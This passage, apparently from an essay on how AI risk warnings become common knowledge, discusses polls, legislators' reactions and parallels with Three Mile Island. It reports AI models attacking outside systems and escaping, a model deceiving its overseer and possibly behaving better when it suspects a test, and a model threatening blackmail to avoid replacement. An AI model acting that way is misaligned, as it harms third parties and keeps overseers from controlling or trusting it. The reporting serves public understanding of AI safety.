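Legislators reacted within two days. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first." Ted Cruz, who had chaired a hearing on winning the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Representative Don Beyer was concerned with what other members believed, and hoped such warnings would "help my colleagues understand" the need for regulation. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter calling for an international treaty.

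Cruz's remark was perhaps the most informative, because other Republicans had expected him to say the opposite, though it was also easy to make. In *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, the blogger Josh of Arc (2026) thought a broad shift in opinion was under way, but the writer Claire Berlinski replied that she saw only a minor stir on social media and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. The "Rogue AI" hearing three weeks later counts somewhat against her prediction, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had already given senators a reason to hold it. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned.

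AI company leaders had also been questioning the pace of development before the resignation. Sam Altman said in a podcast after the July attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" two days before the resignation (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Dario Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after the resignation. He may have been planning the essay for weeks, and the resignation may have affected only its timing. But the resignation probably made it easier for his rivals to agree in public, since by then silence would have looked strange.

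A researcher could sign a statement and a senator could call a hearing, but a member of the public who read the post and believed it had nothing obvious to do and no reason to expect other readers to act with her. Fortune faulted Coxon for leaving the most essential question unanswered. Voters in one Michigan district could at least vote for William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House who, according to Common Dreams, repeated Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives and asked for a pause on both AI models and data centers.

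### What a poll's readers can't see

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A worried person who had thought herself unusual would learn from the poll that she was in the majority. Publishing such a result is the standard remedy for pluralistic ignorance. It tells her more about national opinion than a view counter can, because the pollsters chose respondents to represent the whole country, but she can't tell who else has read it.

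Suppose Carla and Luis are neighbors, and each would join a local campaign on AI if the other were at least 60 percent likely to join. Anyone who hasn't heard about the poll assumes that few people are worried and doesn't join. Carla reads it and concludes that Luis is 73 percent likely to be concerned. But if only one adult in ten has heard of the poll, the chance that Luis is both concerned and aware that others are is 0.73 × 0.1, or about 7 percent, so Carla doesn't join either. If a presenter had read out the result during a broadcast that nine adults in ten were watching, the chance would be 0.73 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, and both could join.

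Politicians are better placed than Carla, because campaign managers in both parties read the same polls in an election year and know that their opponents do. For them a poll can be close to a public event. They will have noticed Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), in which 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. A Republican candidate may still discount that result, because Republican primary voters are less worried than the public as a whole. In YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

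These figures also depend on what the pollsters asked. Public First's respondents could choose among several levels of risk, and 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Only 17 percent thought it almost certain. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all 63 percent as afraid. Earlier, in the spring, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction likely, while just 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, only about 2 percent both thought it likely and put AI in their top two.

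SmarterArticles concludes that people believe the danger is real and do nothing about it. Its most striking evidence is that only about 300 people joined a London march that the organizers called the largest protest yet on AI safety. But the march took place in February, so it can't show how people responded to the September warnings. Comparing the 63 percent with an earlier survey can't show that September changed minds either, because the questions were worded differently. When Quinnipiac repeated a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers had changed little since March.

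The polls agree most on the general view that AI is moving too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted AI companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64 percent, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes a public that wants AI development slowed but not halted. To find out whether an event had created common knowledge, pollsters would also have to ask people how many of their neighbors they think are worried, and how many they think those neighbors believe are worried. They could ask the same people both questions before and after the next widely seen warning.

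### A test report without victims

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that grew out of the Bletchley summit, tests advanced models for dangerous behavior. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took hostile action against a real software project outside the test and tried to deceive the person in charge of it. The institute published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that nobody was harmed.

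A specialist would find the follow-up more troubling than the incident. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

In some ways this report is better evidence than Coxon's post. A government body observed the behavior, repeated it and published the results, while Coxon reported what people had told him. But a report like this is much less likely to reach a large audience. Nobody lost money or went without electricity, so there was no victim to interview. The report came out three months after the test, and readers need some technical knowledge to see why the replays matter.

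Readers who have that knowledge can still interpret it differently. One may conclude that the model knowingly did harm, while another may point out that the testers had left internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off, so ordinary users would not encounter the same behavior. The results for newer Claude models are also ambiguous. These models attacked less often, which suggests that Anthropic is making progress, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may just behave better when they suspect a test.

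OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in the same month had an identifiable victim, so an outside company could confirm the intrusion and senators could name the company attacked. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and OpenAI paused its own training.

The institute's report could still be close to a public event for the few hundred people who run such tests, because they read the same publications and know one another's work. Companies could also act on some of the lessons without coordinating. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some tests and added safeguards after their models escaped that summer.

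### Signals that few people share

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long document on how the model behaved in tests. Few people read the whole document, so someone who finds an alarming passage on page 90 can't assume that anyone else has read it. Journalists occasionally bring one of these passages to a wide audience. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The story was easy to retell, and news outlets around the world repeated it. Skeptics replied that the testers had set up the situation to produce the threat.

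Benchmark results, which measure how well a model performs a set of tasks, attract fewer readers and don't tell a story. Even a momentous result can leave most people unsure what it means. On the Tuesday that Coxon resigned, reports spread on X that an unreleased OpenAI model had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Josh of Arc recalls that much of the early discussion was wrong, and that the model turned out not to have solved the full problem. A mathematician could work out what the model had achieved and why it was remarkable, but everyone else had to wait for an explanation, and by evening they were reading about extinction.

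Gradual change is less effective at creating common knowledge, which Egyptian governments exploited when they shrank the loaf of bread instead of raising its price. A chatbot that improves every month surprises its users at different times, usually when they are using it alone. A manager may notice in March that it can write her reports, and her colleague may notice in June, but neither can name a date when everyone knew.

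Private briefings can be enough for a small group that has to act together, such as the Senate, but outsiders can only guess what was said. When companies keep incidents to themselves, outsiders don't even know that something happened. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix warn that companies' private development of AI is a serious threat to society.

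A similar silence preceded the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency water. The reactor was running at 9 percent of its full power, and nobody was hurt. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos urging it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. After 1979, one of the new institute's tasks was to circulate reports of this kind.

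Weak signals can still prepare people for later events. Coxon's readers had spent months hearing about escaped models and electricity bills, and reporters who wanted to check his claims could consult system cards and test reports. Such findings are unlikely to set off joint action by themselves, but they can help people agree on what an accident means when one happens.

### What would make an incident public

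If AI agents disrupted payment systems in several countries for an afternoon, shoppers would be unable to pay and would see that the people behind them in line couldn't either. Television channels would drop their normal programs to cover it. By evening, nearly everyone would know about the failure and know that everyone else did too, without having to trust a company's account or a view counter.

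People would not know at first what had caused a failure involving AI agents. It would be an argument for better security if criminals had directed the agents, and for slowing down AI development if the agents had acted on their own. After Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter's commission took about seven months to publish its findings. Political parties would settle on explanations of an AI failure much sooner. An investigator would need access to the companies' records within days, and people on both sides would need to have accepted her as impartial before the failure. Evidence from the victims would also help, because they have no reason to protect the company that built the agents.

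The companies and governments would also need to agree in advance on when to switch systems off, which the signatories of the Paris Call did not do. Suppose they had agreed that if an agent attacked outside systems without instructions, every company would suspend similar agents until outside evaluators had examined them. After a public failure of this kind, each company would know what its rivals were about to do. Companies that mainly wanted to get ahead would still need to face penalties, however public the failure was.

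### The wrong danger

A very public accident can also fix attention on a lesser danger. Three Mile Island exposed people nearby to less radiation, on average, than a chest X-ray, and most studies have found no clear effect on their health. Air pollution from coal plants was meanwhile killing many people every year, but there was no single event for newscasters like Walter Cronkite to announce. The climate scientist James Hansen and Pushker Kharecha estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

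Something similar could happen with AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. After an ambiguous accident, many of them would probably look for a human culprit. Legislators might respond with longer prison sentences for hackers, which would do nothing about a system that had escaped its makers' control. Similarly, if anger over data centers led a state to ban new ones, a company could train the same model elsewhere. Bode fears the opposite mistake, that talk of extinction will distract people from regulators' everyday failures.

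Common knowledge makes such a mistake hard to correct because people keep acting on what they expect of one another, even after privately changing their minds. In the 1980s, an engineer who knew that coal was killing more people than nuclear power still needed support for a new reactor from lenders, regulators and customers who all expected one another to oppose it.
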